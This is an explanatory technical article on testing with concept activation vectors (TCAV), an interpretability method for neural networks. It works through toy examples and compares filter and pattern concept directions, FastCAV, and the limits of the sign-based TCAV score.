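# Testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV) and its extensions

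## The question TCAV asks, and the parts of a network it uses

Testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV) measures how a trained neural network's output responds to a concept that a person chooses, such as "striped". The person supplies examples of the concept, perhaps thirty photographs of striped things, and picks a class that the network can recognise, perhaps "zebra". The result is the fraction of zebra pictures for which shifting the network's internal activations slightly towards "striped" raises the score for "zebra".

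Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) introduced TCAV for image classifiers in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, and presented it at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2018. The method belongs to interpretability, the branch of machine learning that studies what happens inside models. Later researchers applied it outside image classification. For example, *Bias Analysis of L2 Speaking Assessment Systems Using Concept Activation Vectors* (2026) applies it to models that grade the speech of second-language learners.

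### What heatmaps leave out

When Kim and colleagues wrote about TCAV, saliency maps were a popular way to explain an image classifier's decision. A saliency map is a heatmap of one picture that weights each pixel by how much a small change in it would change the class score. Kim's slides for the conference talk, *Interpretability beyond feature attribution*, use a photograph that a classifier had labelled "cash machine". A heatmap shows which pixels mattered, but Kim wanted to know whether the person, the glasses or the paper in the picture mattered, which of these mattered more, and whether the answer held for all the classifier's other cash-machine predictions. The network's input features were pixels, and none of them stood for a concept such as "glasses".

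There are two complaints about heatmaps. Each heatmap covers only one picture, so anyone who wants a conclusion about a whole class has to look through the pictures one by one. The user also can't choose which concepts the map picks out. Kim and colleagues gave the example of two cat pictures where the ears light up more brightly in one map than in the other. The maps don't show how important ears are to the class "cat". Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026) make the same point in *α-TCAV*, writing that a heatmap shows where the important features are in a picture but not what they are.

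Heatmaps still have reliability problems of their own. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) note that different heatmap methods can give substantially different explanations of the same prediction, and that some are insensitive to the network's parameters. They nevertheless recommend these methods for triage and debugging.

Kim and colleagues described interpreting a network as translating between two spaces. The network's state is a point in a space whose axes are things like pixel values and internal numbers. People think in a space whose axes are concepts, and nobody has a full list of those concepts. An interpretation is a function from the first space to the second. TCAV is an attempt at a linear function, built one concept at a time from examples. The design goals followed from this: a user should need little expertise, be able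 to test any concept (including one absent from the training labels), not have to retrain or alter the network, and get one number for a whole class. However, TCAV gives no information about a concept that nobody thought to supply.

### Cutting the network in two

*8.1 Feedforward Neural Networks* on artint.info defines a feedforward network as a chain of functions, each of which takes a list of numbers and returns another list. Each function is a layer. In an image classifier, the first list holds pixel values and the last holds one number per class.

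An input's activation at a layer is the (usually long) list of numbers that the layer produces for that input. Many image networks arrange a layer's output as a grid with several channels at each position, and TCAV flattens the grid into a single list. A layer 14 positions wide, 14 high and 512 channels deep gives an activation of 100,352 numbers, so each input is a point in a space with 100,352 dimensions.

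TCAV splits the network into two parts at a layer $l$ that the analyst chooses. The first part, $f_l$, contains the layers up to and including $l$ and maps the input $x$ to its activation at that layer. The second part, $h_l$, contains the remaining layers and maps that activation to the outputs. The split marks where the analyst will examine and perturb the activation, and it doesn't change the network's computation.

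The outputs of interest are the logits, the raw scores that a classifier gives the classes before it turns them into probabilities. The logit of class $k$ for input $x$ is

$$h_{l,k}(f_l(x)).$$

If a two-class network gives "zebra" a logit of 6 and "horse" a logit of 4, softmax converts these to probabilities of 88% and 12%. Logits are cleaner to study because the probability of "zebra" falls when the logit for "horse" rises, even if the logit for "zebra" stays the same.

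As a toy example, suppose layer $l$ has only two numbers, $a_1$ and $a_2$, and the second part of the network computes the zebra logit as $a_1a_2 + a_1$. A photograph with activation (3, 1) then has a zebra logit of 3 × 1 + 3 = 6.

### Slopes, directions and dividing lines

The gradient of a logit is the list of its slopes, one for each number in the activation. Each slope is how fast the logit rises when that number alone goes up. In the toy network the slopes are $a_2 + 1$ and $a_1$, so at (3, 1) the gradient is (2, 3). Raising the second number by 0.01 raises the logit by 0.03.

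A network rarely represents a concept with a single number, so TCAV needs the slope along a direction that changes many numbers at once, called the directional derivative. Math Insight's *An introduction to the directional derivative and the gradient* illustrates it with a mountainside, where the ground may climb steeply, run level or drop away depending on which way a walker faces. The directional derivative is the dot product of the gradient and a direction of length 1, found by multiplying them number by number and adding up the products. At the point (3, 1), where the gradient is (2, 3), the slope along the direction (0.8, 0.6) is 2 × 0.8 + 3 × 0.6 = 3.4. A step of length 0.01 that way should raise the logit by about 0.034, and direct calculation confirms this, with the logit rising from 6 to 6.03405.

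When the direction is a concept activation vector (CAV), meaning a direction that points from comparison examples towards examples of the concept, this slope is the conceptual sensitivity of the class for that input. With $v$ for the CAV of concept $C$,

$$S_{C,k,l}(x) = \nabla h_{l,k}(f_l(x)) \cdot v.$$

Sensitivity differs between inputs because the second part of the network is generally nonlinear, so its slope depends on the activation. Another photograph, with activation (−2, −3), has a high zebra logit of 4, but the gradient there is (−2, −2) and the slope along (0.8, 0.6) is −2.8. A small push towards "striped" would therefore lower the zebra logit for this picture. A high logit does not imply a positive sensitivity, and the sensitivity for one picture is not enough to describe the whole class.

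The direction often comes from a linear classifier, which multiplies each number in an activation by a fixed weight, adds up the results, subtracts a threshold, and outputs yes if the total is positive. With weights (0.8, 0.6) and a threshold of 2.9, the activation (3, 1) scores 0.1 and counts as striped, while (2, 2) scores −0.1 and does not. The points that score zero form a flat boundary, and the list of weights is a direction at right angles to it, pointing to the striped side. Kim and colleagues took their CAVs from linear classifiers, though there are now other ways to fit the direction.

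### The steps in order

1. The analyst chooses a concept set, such as striped objects, and a comparison set, often of random images.
2. The analyst runs both sets through the first part of the network and records each example's activation at the chosen layer.
3. A linear classifier, or another fitting rule, turns the two groups of activations into a CAV.
4. For every input of the class under study, the analyst computes the directional derivative of the class logit along the CAV.
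5. The share of those inputs with a positive derivative is the TCAV score.
6. The analyst repeats the procedure with fresh random examples and keeps the result only if a statistical test separates the scores from what chance would give.

TCAV does not change the network's weights. It needs the network's activations and gradients, so outsiders cannot use it on a model if they can only send inputs and read outputs.

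### Readable, responsive, causal

Saying that a network "uses stripes" can mean three things: an observer can tell from a layer's activations whether an image is striped, the zebra logit changes when the activation moves in the striped direction, or stripes on the animal make the network answer "zebra". Each can be true without the others, and much of the argument over TCAV comes from confusing them.

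A concept can be read from a layer if a classifier can tell activations for the concept from other activations on examples it has not seen. High accuracy shows that the layer contains the information. But as Barez and colleagues point out, a layer can contain information left over from earlier processing that no later layer uses, and a classifier can also succeed by picking up something merely correlated with the concept. Similarly, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, cite work on human vision in which researchers could decode an object's category from broad parts of the visual system, but only some of those parts predicted how people categorised it.

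Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, trained a vision transformer to count black shapes on a grid, from 1 to 10, until it made no errors. A vision transformer is a network that cuts an image into patches and keeps a separate activation for each patch, plus one summary activation for the whole image. They ran two tests at each of the network's 12 layers. In one, they used linear classifiers to try to read the count from the activations. In the other, they transplanted activations between pictures with different counts and checked whether the network's answer changed.

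The two tests disagreed in both directions. In the middle layers, classifiers recovered the count only weakly from patches that contained a shape, yet transplanting one of those patches could flip the answer from 1 to 2. In the final layers, classifiers read the count from these patches with over 90% accuracy, but transplanting one had no effect. The architecture may partly explain the final-layer result, since a standard network of this type takes its answer from the summary activation, and nothing uses the patches after the last layer. However, classifiers could also read the count from the summary activation with over 90% accuracy by the middle layers, while transplanting it could change the answer only near the end.

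TCAV goes further than a classifier on activations because it also measures how the network's prediction responds to a concept. According to Schnoor and colleagues, the accuracy of the CAV's classifier shows whether the network encodes the concept, and the directional derivatives show whether the prediction uses it. "Uses" is probably too strong, for reasons given below, but gradients do provide information beyond whether the concept can be read from the activations.

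Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) found some evidence for this in *Decodability is Not Causality*, which studied a linear classifier that predicts truthfulness from the activations of Google's language model Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. They broke the activations down into 16,384 component features and ranked these twice, once by how closely each lined up with the classifier's weights and once by how steeply the model's preference for "True" over "False" responded to it. The top 100 features in each ranking had 12 in common, which is far more than the 0.6 expected by chance but still a small minority. Removing features that ranked high on both lists flipped the model's answer on 13 to 27% of statements. Removing an equal number that ranked high only for the classifier flipped 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%. The study covers one classifier on one model, but the order of these effects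 was the same across five repetitions and on held-out data.

Barez and colleagues place CAVs among the methods that in general give no causal evidence about a concept's role unless they are combined with an intervention, such as adding the direction to the activations while the model runs. That seems right about the concept but a little too strict about the direction, because the derivative gives the exact rate at which the second part of the network changes the logit when the activation moves a very short way along $v$. The derivative doesn't show whether a push of realistic size would have the same effect, or whether $v$ stands only for stripes. Even a successful full-sized intervention has limits because, as Hu and colleagues stress, the same effect on the output can fit several accounts of what the component does.

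*Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)* (Goyal, Feder and colleagues, 2019), which Kim co-authored, defined a measure of whether a concept in the picture, such as stripes, causes the prediction. The measure is the classifier's average output when someone intervenes to put the concept into the image, minus its average output when someone intervenes to leave it out, with everything else about the scene unchanged. In the paper's example, cars and bicycles usually appear together in the training set, but if editing the cars out leaves the "bicycle" output unchanged, cars have no causal effect on it.

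Goyal and colleagues compared TCAV scores with causal effects on images of a single coloured bar, where the class was the bar's orientation and the concept was its colour. With colours balanced across the classes, the causal effect of colour was zero and TCAV also gave colour no importance. They then made 90% of horizontal bars red and 90% of vertical bars green. Recolouring a bar still did not change the network's prediction, but the TCAV score for colour was 1.0. They suspected that the correlation between colour and class was responsible. A plausible explanation is that a CAV fitted to mostly vertical green bars points partly towards "vertical".

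The same gap can arise even when the CAV isn't faulty, because TCAV moves the activation along one line and a change in the scene may not follow that line. In the toy network, suppose someone paints out the stripes in the photograph with activation (3, 1), and the activation moves to (2, 2). The linear classifier above now classifies the photograph as not striped. The sensitivity at the original point was 3.4, yet the zebra logit is still 2 × 2 + 2 = 6, because the edit also shifted the activation along other directions and the effects cancelled.

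Measuring the causal effect directly is easy for coloured bars but hard for a zebra's stripes, because nobody can take the same photograph of the animal without them. Goyal and colleagues trained a generative model to produce the missing pictures, but warned that such a model can learn the same correlations and, for example, add cars to a street when asked for a bicycle.

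## From example sets to a concept direction

A CAV is an estimate of the direction that represents a concept, such as "striped", in a space with perhaps 100,000 dimensions. The analyst infers this direction from a few dozen examples of the concept and a few dozen of something else. There are several ways to do this, and on the same examples they can give opposite results for whether the concept raises or lowers a logit.

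### The original recipe

In some of Kim and colleagues' 2018 tests, 30 images from a search engine were enough for a concept set. The examples can also come from a dataset that already has labels for the concept. The activations of the concept set and of a random comparison set form two groups of points.

The analyst trains a linear classifier to tell the clouds apart and keeps its weights $w$. If the concept examples carry the label +1 and the comparison examples −1, the weights point to the concept side. Swapping the labels would reverse the direction and the sign of every sensitivity. Dividing the weights by their length gives the CAV:

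$$v = \frac{w}{\lVert w\rVert}.$$

The division doesn't affect whether a sensitivity is positive, but it makes the sizes easier to compare between concepts.

In a space with 100,352 dimensions, infinitely many flat boundaries can almost always separate 60 examples perfectly, whatever their labels. The concept direction therefore depends heavily on the fitting rule. Perfect accuracy on the training examples also provides no evidence about the network, so accuracy should be measured on fresh examples.

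### Directions from classifiers

Write $a_i$ for the activation of example $i$ and $t_i$ for its label. According to Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating Neural Space*, the most common classifier for CAVs is the linear support vector machine (SVM). It finds the weights $w$ and offset $b$ that minimise

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max\bigl(0,\;1-t_i(w\cdot a_i+b)\bigr)+\lambda\lVert w\rVert^2.$$

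The first term is zero for an example that is on the correct side of the boundary and far enough from it, and grows as the example approaches or crosses the boundary. The second term penalises large weights, which favours a wide margin between the two sets of examples. $\lambda$ sets the trade-off between the two terms.

Logistic regression models the probability that an example shows the concept as

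$$P(t=+1\mid a)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot a+b)}}$$

and picks the weights that make the observed labels most probable. Two other options, ridge and lasso regression, treat the labels as numbers to predict with the smallest squared error. Ridge penalises the overall length of the weights. Lasso penalises their absolute sizes, which drives many of them to exactly zero.

A direction from any of these classifiers is a filter CAV. Its weights describe how best to combine the activation values to tell striped examples from unstriped ones, not how stripes change the activation. A value that stripes don't affect can still get a large weight if it helps cancel noise in another value.

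### Directions from averages

Pahde and colleagues proposed running the regression the other way round. A filter CAV comes from predicting the label from the activation, and their pattern CAV comes from predicting the activation from the label. That splits into one simple regression for each activation number, and the slopes together form the direction:

$$v\;\propto\;\frac{\operatorname{cov}(a,t)}{\operatorname{var}(t)}.$$

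For yes/no labels this has a simpler form. Use labels 1 and 0, let $p$ be the share of examples that show the concept, and write $\mu_c$ and $\mu_r$ for the mean activations of the concept set and the comparison set. Then $\operatorname{cov}(a,t)=p(1-p)(\mu_c-\mu_r)$ and $\operatorname{var}(t)=p(1-p)$, so

$$v\;\propto\;\mu_c-\mu_r.$$

The pattern CAV is the mean activation of the concept examples minus the mean activation of the non-concept examples. Labelling the examples +1 and −1 instead of 1 and 0 halves the vector's length but keeps its direction. The calculation has no penalty strength to tune and needs no iterative optimisation.

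Schmalwasser, Penzel and colleagues (2025), in *FastCAV*, take the mean of the concept set and subtract the mean of all the examples pooled together:

$$v\;\propto\;\mu_c-\mu_{\text{all}}.$$

Since $\mu_{\text{all}}=p\mu_c+(1-p)\mu_r$, the difference $\mu_c-\mu_{\text{all}}$ equals $(1-p)(\mu_c-\mu_r)$. Rescaled to length 1, it is exactly the pattern CAV for yes/no labels. Pahde and colleagues recommend this direction because it differs from the SVM's, whereas Schmalwasser and colleagues recommend it because it comes close to the SVM's with a fraction of the computation.

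### A case in two dimensions

Suppose a layer has only two numbers. In striped pictures the first number is higher by 1 on average and the second is the same as in other pictures, so the means differ by (1, 0). Within each set both numbers have a variance of 1, and they tend to rise and fall together, perhaps because both respond to a picture's contrast. Their covariance matrix is

$$\Sigma=\begin{pmatrix}1&0.8\\0.8&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

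The pattern CAV is (1, 0). For the filter CAV, take Fisher's linear discriminant, which is the best linear separator when both clouds are Gaussian (bell-shaped) and share a covariance matrix. Its weights are

$$w\;\propto\;\Sigma^{-1}(\mu_c-\mu_r)=\frac{1}{0.36}\begin{pmatrix}1&-0.8\\-0.8&1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix}\;\propto\;\begin{pmatrix}1\\-0.8\end{pmatrix}.$$

The second number gets a negative weight, even though stripes don't change it, because it varies with contrast. Subtracting 0.8 times the second number from the first removes much of the scatter that contrast causes. The gap between the means stays at 1 while the standard deviation falls from 1 to 0.6, so the best threshold classifies 80% of examples correctly instead of 69%.

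This improves the classifier but can ruin the sensitivity. Suppose a class's logit has the gradient (0.5, 1). The sensitivity along the pattern CAV is 0.5 × 1 + 1 × 0 = 0.5. The filter CAV, scaled to length 1, is about (0.78, −0.62), so the sensitivity along it is 0.5 × 0.78 − 1 × 0.62 = −0.23. An analyst using the pattern CAV would conclude that "striped" raises the logit, while one using the filter CAV would conclude that it lowers it. The filter CAV's result is negative only because of its second component. The pattern CAV's 0.5 is the correct sensitivity for an activation that moves the way striped pictures differ from the rest.

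The filter CAV also depends on the strength of the penalty. Ridge regression with penalty strength $\lambda$ gives a direction proportional to (1, −0.8/(1 + $\lambda$)). With $\lambda$ = 1 that is (1, −0.4), and the sensitivity is positive again. As the penalty grows, the filter CAV approaches the pattern CAV.

### When the two directions agree

If the scatter within each set were the same in every direction, $\Sigma$ would be a multiple of the identity matrix, and multiplying by its inverse would not change the direction. Schmalwasser and colleagues use this in their theoretical justification of FastCAV, which assumes that both sets have Gaussian activations, equal size, and the same scatter in every direction. Under these assumptions, FastCAV gives the Fisher direction on average.

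The FastCAV paper connects its method to the SVM through an older result that an SVM's direction equals the Fisher direction computed on the support vectors alone. Support vectors are the examples on or inside the margin, which determine the boundary. In very high dimensions, most examples are support vectors. Across the seven networks tested, they made up 52 to 88% of concept images and 79 to nearly 100% of random ones. The paper describes its assumptions as strong and unlikely to hold in practice, so the case for FastCAV depends on measurements.

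Schmalwasser and colleagues compared FastCAV with SVMs on eight image networks. They took texture concepts such as "polka-dotted" from a labelled image collection and sampled 60 concept images and 60 random ones at a time. FastCAV was on average 46.4 times faster, and at most 63.6 times, because it only averages the activations, whereas their SVM training makes repeated passes over them. On one large network, RegNetY, the SVM computations for all the layers exceeded a four-day limit. Speed matters because TCAV's significance test needs many CAVs for each concept. FastCAV's speed also let them follow a network through training from scratch, computing CAVs against 100 random sets after every epoch (one pass through the training data).

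FastCAV was faster than the SVM without being less accurate on average. On held-out images, it separated concept from random images slightly better than the SVM on six of the seven networks where both methods finished, with average accuracies between 82 and 95%. In comparisons of individual CAVs, FastCAV was more accurate in 43.6% of cases and the SVM in 36.9%, and they tied in the rest.

Large gaps in accuracy were rare. At layer 10 of the vision transformer ViT-B/16, for example, the SVM reached 95% for one CAV and FastCAV 55%, barely better than guessing. Schmalwasser and colleagues think the likely cause is that the means of the two sets were close together compared with the scatter around them, which is when a classifier gains most from using the covariance. An analyst using FastCAV can catch such cases by checking accuracy on held-out examples. Schmalwasser and colleagues also recommend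 at least 60 examples per concept, twice the number in the smallest 2018 tests.

The directions were fairly close, with an average cosine similarity between 0.81 and 0.90 depending on the network (1 means the directions are identical, and 0 means they are at right angles). But directions nearly as close can still give opposite signs, as the two in the worked example did with a cosine similarity of 0.78.

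Schmalwasser and colleagues repeated some of the 2018 TCAV experiments on GoogLeNet, an image classifier, and reached the same broad conclusions with either estimator. "Red" mattered most for the fire engine class, and "striped" influenced the zebra class. The choice of estimator may therefore hardly matter when a class obviously depends on an ordinary texture or colour. Such cases are weak tests, though, because the effect is large enough to detect even with a rough estimate of the direction.

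### Tests with known directions

Pahde and colleagues' objection to filters comes from brain imaging, where researchers had noticed that a classifier's weights mix the signal of interest with whatever helps suppress noise. They use "distractor" for anything in the activations unrelated to the concept label, including other concepts.

In one of Pahde and colleagues' toy experiments, the concept shifts points along the horizontal axis, and the rest is random scatter. When they multiplied every horizontal value by 1,000, the pattern CAV's horizontal entry grew by the same factor. In logistic regression without a penalty, the horizontal weight shrinks by that factor, because larger values need a smaller weight to produce the same output, and the filter CAV turns towards the vertical axis. Rescaling the activations to a common range before fitting reduces the problem, but they say people commonly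 skip that step.

Rescaling a layer's numbers can flip the sign of the filter direction's sensitivity. If we halve the first number in the two-number layer above and double the next layer's weights on it, the network's outputs stay the same and the gradient becomes (1, 1). The difference of means becomes (0.5, 0), so the sensitivity along it, before normalizing to length 1, is still 0.5. But the filter direction becomes proportional to (2, −0.8), and its sensitivity goes from negative to positive. I think this is the best argument for using the pattern CAV in TCAV, because a result about a network shouldn't depend on the units of its internal numbers.

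Two further toy experiments rotated a source of noise. In the first, the pattern CAV stayed on the concept's axis at every angle, while the filter CAV tilted away from it. The tilt reduced the scatter along the filter CAV, much as in the worked example. The second experiment used a linear model with weights (1, −1) and a concept that moves points along (1, 1). These two directions are at right angles, so the model does not respond to the concept. Sensitivity along the pattern CAV was zero at every noise angle, but sensitivity along the SVM's direction varied with the angle. A linear model has the same slope everywhere, so even a slight tilt in the CAV gives every input a sensitivity of the same sign and makes the TCAV score 0 or 1.

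Pahde and colleagues inserted concepts into images so that they could measure the concepts' true directions in real networks. They added a timestamp to 1% of the melanoma images in ISIC2019, a collection of about 25,000 skin photographs, and brightened 20% of the hand X-rays in one age group of the Pediatric Bone Age dataset. The third dataset, FunnyBirds, consists of synthetic birds with interchangeable parts. For each test image, they produced one version with the concept and one without it, and took the difference between the two versions' activations as the true direction.

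In all 13 convolutional layers of the VGG16 network, and on all three datasets, the pattern CAV was closer to the true direction than the SVM's filter CAV. Rescaling the activations first improved the filter CAVs, but the pattern CAVs were still closer. This is partly because the true direction is an average of differences between activations with and without the concept. That average is itself a difference of means, so the test favors an estimator that computes one. The test still makes sense if "the striped direction" means the change that adding stripes would cause.

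Pahde and colleagues also used FunnyBirds to test the TCAV score itself. They generated ten classes, each defined by a single part, either one of four yellow beaks or one of six wings that differ in shape and colour. The other parts varied at random, so a network could recognise the class only from that part. A score near 0.5 would wrongly suggest that the part doesn't matter. They therefore measured each score's distance from 0.5, which can be at most 0.5, and averaged it over the ten classes.

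| Network | Pattern CAV | Filter CAVs (lasso, logistic, ridge, SVM) |
|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 0.5, the maximum | below the maximum |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 0.5, the maximum | below the maximum |
| ResNet18 | 0.5, the maximum | 0.5, the maximum |

Maps of sensitivity across the picture suggest a reason for the difference. On VGG16, the pattern CAV gave positive sensitivity at the wing and little elsewhere. The filter CAV gave noisy values throughout, and for some wings the negative noise outweighed the positive signal. In ResNet18's last convolutional layer, positive sensitivity spread over the whole 7 × 7 grid of positions, which left little room for noise from irrelevant places.

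The measure treats scores of 0 and 1 as equally good, so it can show that an estimator detects some consistent influence, but not that the estimator gets the sign right. The birds are also much simpler than photographs, with one relevant part per class and no correlation between parts.

Pahde and colleagues also tested CAVs by using them to repair networks. They retrained networks with a penalty on the squared sensitivity along the CAV of an unwanted feature, so that the networks would stop relying on that feature. For ResNet18 and the skin-image timestamp, accuracy on images that all carried the timestamp rose from 54% to 73% with a pattern CAV and to 59% with an SVM CAV. But the pattern CAV reduced accuracy on clean images more, from 84% to 76%, compared with 82% for the SVM CAV.

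Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, also found that pattern CAVs usually worked better for removing shortcuts from image classifiers, though they did not compare TCAV scores. They warn that if the unwanted feature is correlated with the class, a pattern CAV will mix the two unless all the examples come from one class.

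### Other differences between the sets

That warning applies to any difference of means, because it includes everything that differs on average between the two sets. If the striped photographs in the two-number layer example also happen to be brighter, and this adds 0.8 to the second number, the means differ by (1, 0.8) and the pattern CAV mixes brightness with stripes. Fisher's formula, with the same covariance matrix as before, gives (1, 0), the effect of stripes alone. For a class whose logit has the gradient (0.5, −1), the pattern CAV now gives a misleading negative sensitivity, while the filter CAV gives the correct positive one.

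The filter CAV is correct in this example only by luck. If brightness had added 0.4 to the second number, the filter direction would have been proportional to (0.68, −0.4), which is neither the effect of stripes nor the average difference between the sets. A classifier's weights depend on what separates the examples, regardless of why they differ.

Filter CAVs also pick up unintended features. Kim and colleagues checked some of their CAVs by sorting pictures by the cosine similarity between each picture's activation and the CAV. When they sorted pictures of stripes with a CAV for "CEO", the top three were pinstripes, perhaps because of the suits and ties in the CEO photographs. A CAV for "model women" ranked pictures of women wearing neckties above other pictures of neckties. Sorting is a quick check for any CAV and can reveal unintended features before the analyst computes any scores. The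 remedy is mostly to choose better examples, because when two features always occur together, no estimator can determine from the labels alone which one the analyst meant.

Filter CAVs remain a sensible choice for detecting a concept. In the tests with planted concepts, Pahde and colleagues found that the SVM's direction separated examples with and without the concept better than the pattern CAV did. This differs from the near-tie that Schmalwasser and colleagues measured, possibly because an SVM trained on only 120 examples overfits.

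Pahde and colleagues suggest filter CAVs for post-hoc concept bottleneck models, which convert an activation into concept scores and then predict the class from those scores with a linear classifier. The classifier can compensate for a tilted concept direction, but it needs scores that reliably separate pictures with the concept from pictures without it.

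## What the TCAV score counts

The analyst uses the CAV to compute one slope for each input of the class. The TCAV score is the fraction of these slopes that are positive. Several common interpretations of this score are wrong.

### From slopes to a fraction

The slope for an input $x$ is its conceptual sensitivity $S_{C,k,l}(x)$, the gradient of the class logit at the input's activation dotted with the CAV $v$. If $X_k$ is the set of inputs of class $k$, then

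$$\text{TCAV score}=\frac{\text{number of inputs in }X_k\text{ with positive sensitivity}}{\text{number of inputs in }X_k}.$$

Kim and colleagues put every input with the label $k$ into $X_k$, including those the network gets wrong. *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification* (2021), a paper on attacks against concept-based explanations, instead uses the inputs the network assigns to class $k$. The two sets can differ a lot when the network makes many mistakes, so an analyst should state which one a score covers.

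A score of 1 means that a tiny step towards "striped" raises the zebra logit for every zebra picture. A score of 0.5 means that it does so for half the pictures, and a score of 0 means that it does so for none. Schnoor and colleagues interpret scores near 1, 0.5 and 0 as mostly positive, neutral and mostly negative influence. *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (Wenkmann and Garreau, 2025) describes a low score as a strong negative effect, but the effect may be weak, because slopes of −0.001 for every picture also give a score of 0. A score of 0.5 is not always neutral either, because the concept might raise the logit steeply for half the pictures and lower it steeply for the rest.

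### Why TCAV keeps only the sign

Schrouff, Baur and colleagues (2021) explain in *Best of both worlds*, which Kim co-authored, that TCAV uses signs because nobody knows the scale of the sensitivities in advance. Suppose we halve all the activations in a layer and double the next layer's weights on them. The network computes the same outputs and a pattern CAV keeps its direction, but the gradient doubles. A sensitivity of 3.4 becomes 6.8, and its sign stays the same.

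The TCAV score counts the signs of the sensitivities but ignores their sizes. For example, if five zebra pictures have sensitivities of 0.01, 0.02, 0.01, 0.03 and −5, the TCAV score is 0.8, which suggests that the concept usually helps the class. But the mean sensitivity is about −0.99, which suggests the opposite.

Which summary is better depends on the fifth picture. If it is a mislabelled horse, the sign count is more useful, because one bad picture shouldn't decide the result for the class. If it represents a kind of zebra picture where the concept sharply lowers the logit, the mean is more useful, because the sign count leaves out the size of that effect. The analyst has to look at the individual sensitivities to tell which case applies.

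### Layers where the score can only be 0 or 1

Aslam, Chattha and colleagues (2026), in *E-TCAV*, prove that the score takes only two values if everything after the chosen layer is linear, apart from added constants. In that case the logit is $h_{l,k}(a)=w_k\cdot a+b_k$ for fixed weights $w_k$ and a constant $b_k$. Its gradient is $w_k$ at every activation, so

$$S_{C,k,l}(x)=w_k\cdot v\quad\text{for every }x.$$

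When only a linear layer follows the layer being tested, the score is 1 if $w_k\cdot v$ is positive and 0 otherwise. This is the case for the average-pooling layer near the end of common image networks such as ResNet, Inception and DenseNet.

At such a layer the zebra pictures have no effect on the zebra score. A thousand of them provide no more evidence than one, and pictures of teapots would give the same score. Even an irrelevant concept gets a 0 or a 1 rather than a neutral value, because a CAV estimated from examples is almost never exactly orthogonal to $w_k$.

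Fractions can still appear at these layers when an analyst averages the scores of several CAVs. Aslam and colleagues tested the concept "necktie" on a network that classifies hair as blond or not blond, using 30 SVM CAVs at each layer. At the last layer before pooling in Inception-v3, the average score for "not blond" was 0.533, with a standard deviation of 0.507. Average pooling is linear, so the theorem covers this layer too. Sixteen scores of 1 and 14 scores of 0 would produce these two figures. Each CAV direction raises the logit either for every image or for none, and the result varied between CAVs, so the average does not mean that the necktie direction raises the logit for about half the images. With difference-of-means CAVs, the average score at the same layer was 1.000, with a standard deviation of zero.

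This probably helps explain why Schrouff and colleagues typically got scores close to 0 or 1, instead of 0.5, for irrelevant concepts on two synthetic datasets. When they refitted the CAV on resampled examples, the scores also flipped between the two extremes.

### A higher logit with a lower probability

A step along the CAV usually changes the logits of all the classes, and the probability of "zebra" depends on all of them. Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, derive the relation between the two kinds of slope in a paper about heatmaps. Write $p_j$ for the probability of class $j$ and $S_j$ for the sensitivity of its logit. Applied to a step along a CAV, their formula becomes

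$$\text{slope of }p_k = p_k\Bigl(S_k-\sum_j p_jS_j\Bigr).$$

A class's probability therefore rises only if its logit rises faster than the logits do on average, with each logit weighted by its class's probability.

In the earlier example, the zebra logit is 6, the horse logit is 4, and the probability of "zebra" is 88.1%. If the sensitivities are 1 for "zebra" and 3 for "horse", a step of length 0.1 raises the logits to 6.1 and 4.3, and the probability of "zebra" falls to 85.8%. If the same happened for every zebra picture, the TCAV score would be 1 even though the step always lowered the probability of "zebra".

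A more basic problem is that the probabilities don't determine the logits. *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020) points out that adding the same function of the input to all the logits can change their gradients arbitrarily without changing the network's training loss. In the zebra example, we could subtract twice the activation's distance along the CAV from both logits. The sensitivities would then be −1 for "zebra" and 1 for "horse". The network would still give the same probabilities for every picture, but its TCAV score for "zebra" would be 0 instead of 1.

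One remedy is to differentiate the logarithm of the probability, whose slope is the bracket in the formula above. Lerma and Lucas generally favour gradients of probabilities over gradients of logits, except for methods that work poorly when the probability's gradient vanishes because the network assigns nearly all the probability to one class. A vanishing gradient matters less for TCAV, which uses only the sign of the slope, unless the slope becomes so small that the computer rounds it to zero.

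Kim's code may already differentiate the class probability, whereas the formula in the 2018 paper uses the logit. A PyTorch forum thread, *Gradient of activation arrays*, quotes a function from the code with a comment that the gradient points in the direction that decreases the probability of the class. The derivatives of the logit and the probability can have opposite signs, so interpreting a score requires knowing which one the software computes.

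### Slopes of exactly zero

The formula counts an input only if its sensitivity is above zero, so a sensitivity of exactly zero is treated the same as a negative one. Exact zeros can occur in networks with rectified linear units, which output zero whenever they receive a negative number. If a small step along the CAV affects only units in that state, their outputs stay at zero and the logit doesn't change.

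If 30 of 100 zebra pictures have positive sensitivities and the other 70 have zero, the concept doesn't lower the logit for any picture. But the score is 0.3, which looks like evidence that the concept usually lowers the logit. The score is 0 whether the concept always lowers a class's logit or never changes it.

Reversing the CAV and computing the score again shows how many pictures have zero sensitivity. If none do, the two scores add up to 1. Here they add up to 0.3, so 70% of the pictures have zero sensitivity. Schnoor and colleagues propose a smooth replacement for the sign count that gives such a picture a value of one half. Sensitivities near zero are also a problem, because a slight change in the CAV can flip their signs.

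### Small steps and large ones

The derivative describes an infinitesimal step, but people usually want to know what would happen if the concept were there or not. In the toy network, where the zebra logit is $a_1a_2+a_1$, the photograph with activation (−2, −3) had a logit of 4 and a sensitivity of −2.8 along (0.8, 0.6). After a step of length $t$ in that direction, the logit is

$$4-2.8t+0.48t^2.$$

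A step of length 1 lowers the class score to 1.68, but a step of length 6 raises it to 4.48. TCAV counts this photograph as one where "striped" doesn't help, which is wrong for a large enough step.

Saturation causes a similar problem when the output is a probability. Schrouff and colleagues note that a steep slope might go with a rise from 0.1 to 0.9 or only from 0.9 to 0.92, since the slope doesn't show how much further the output can rise.

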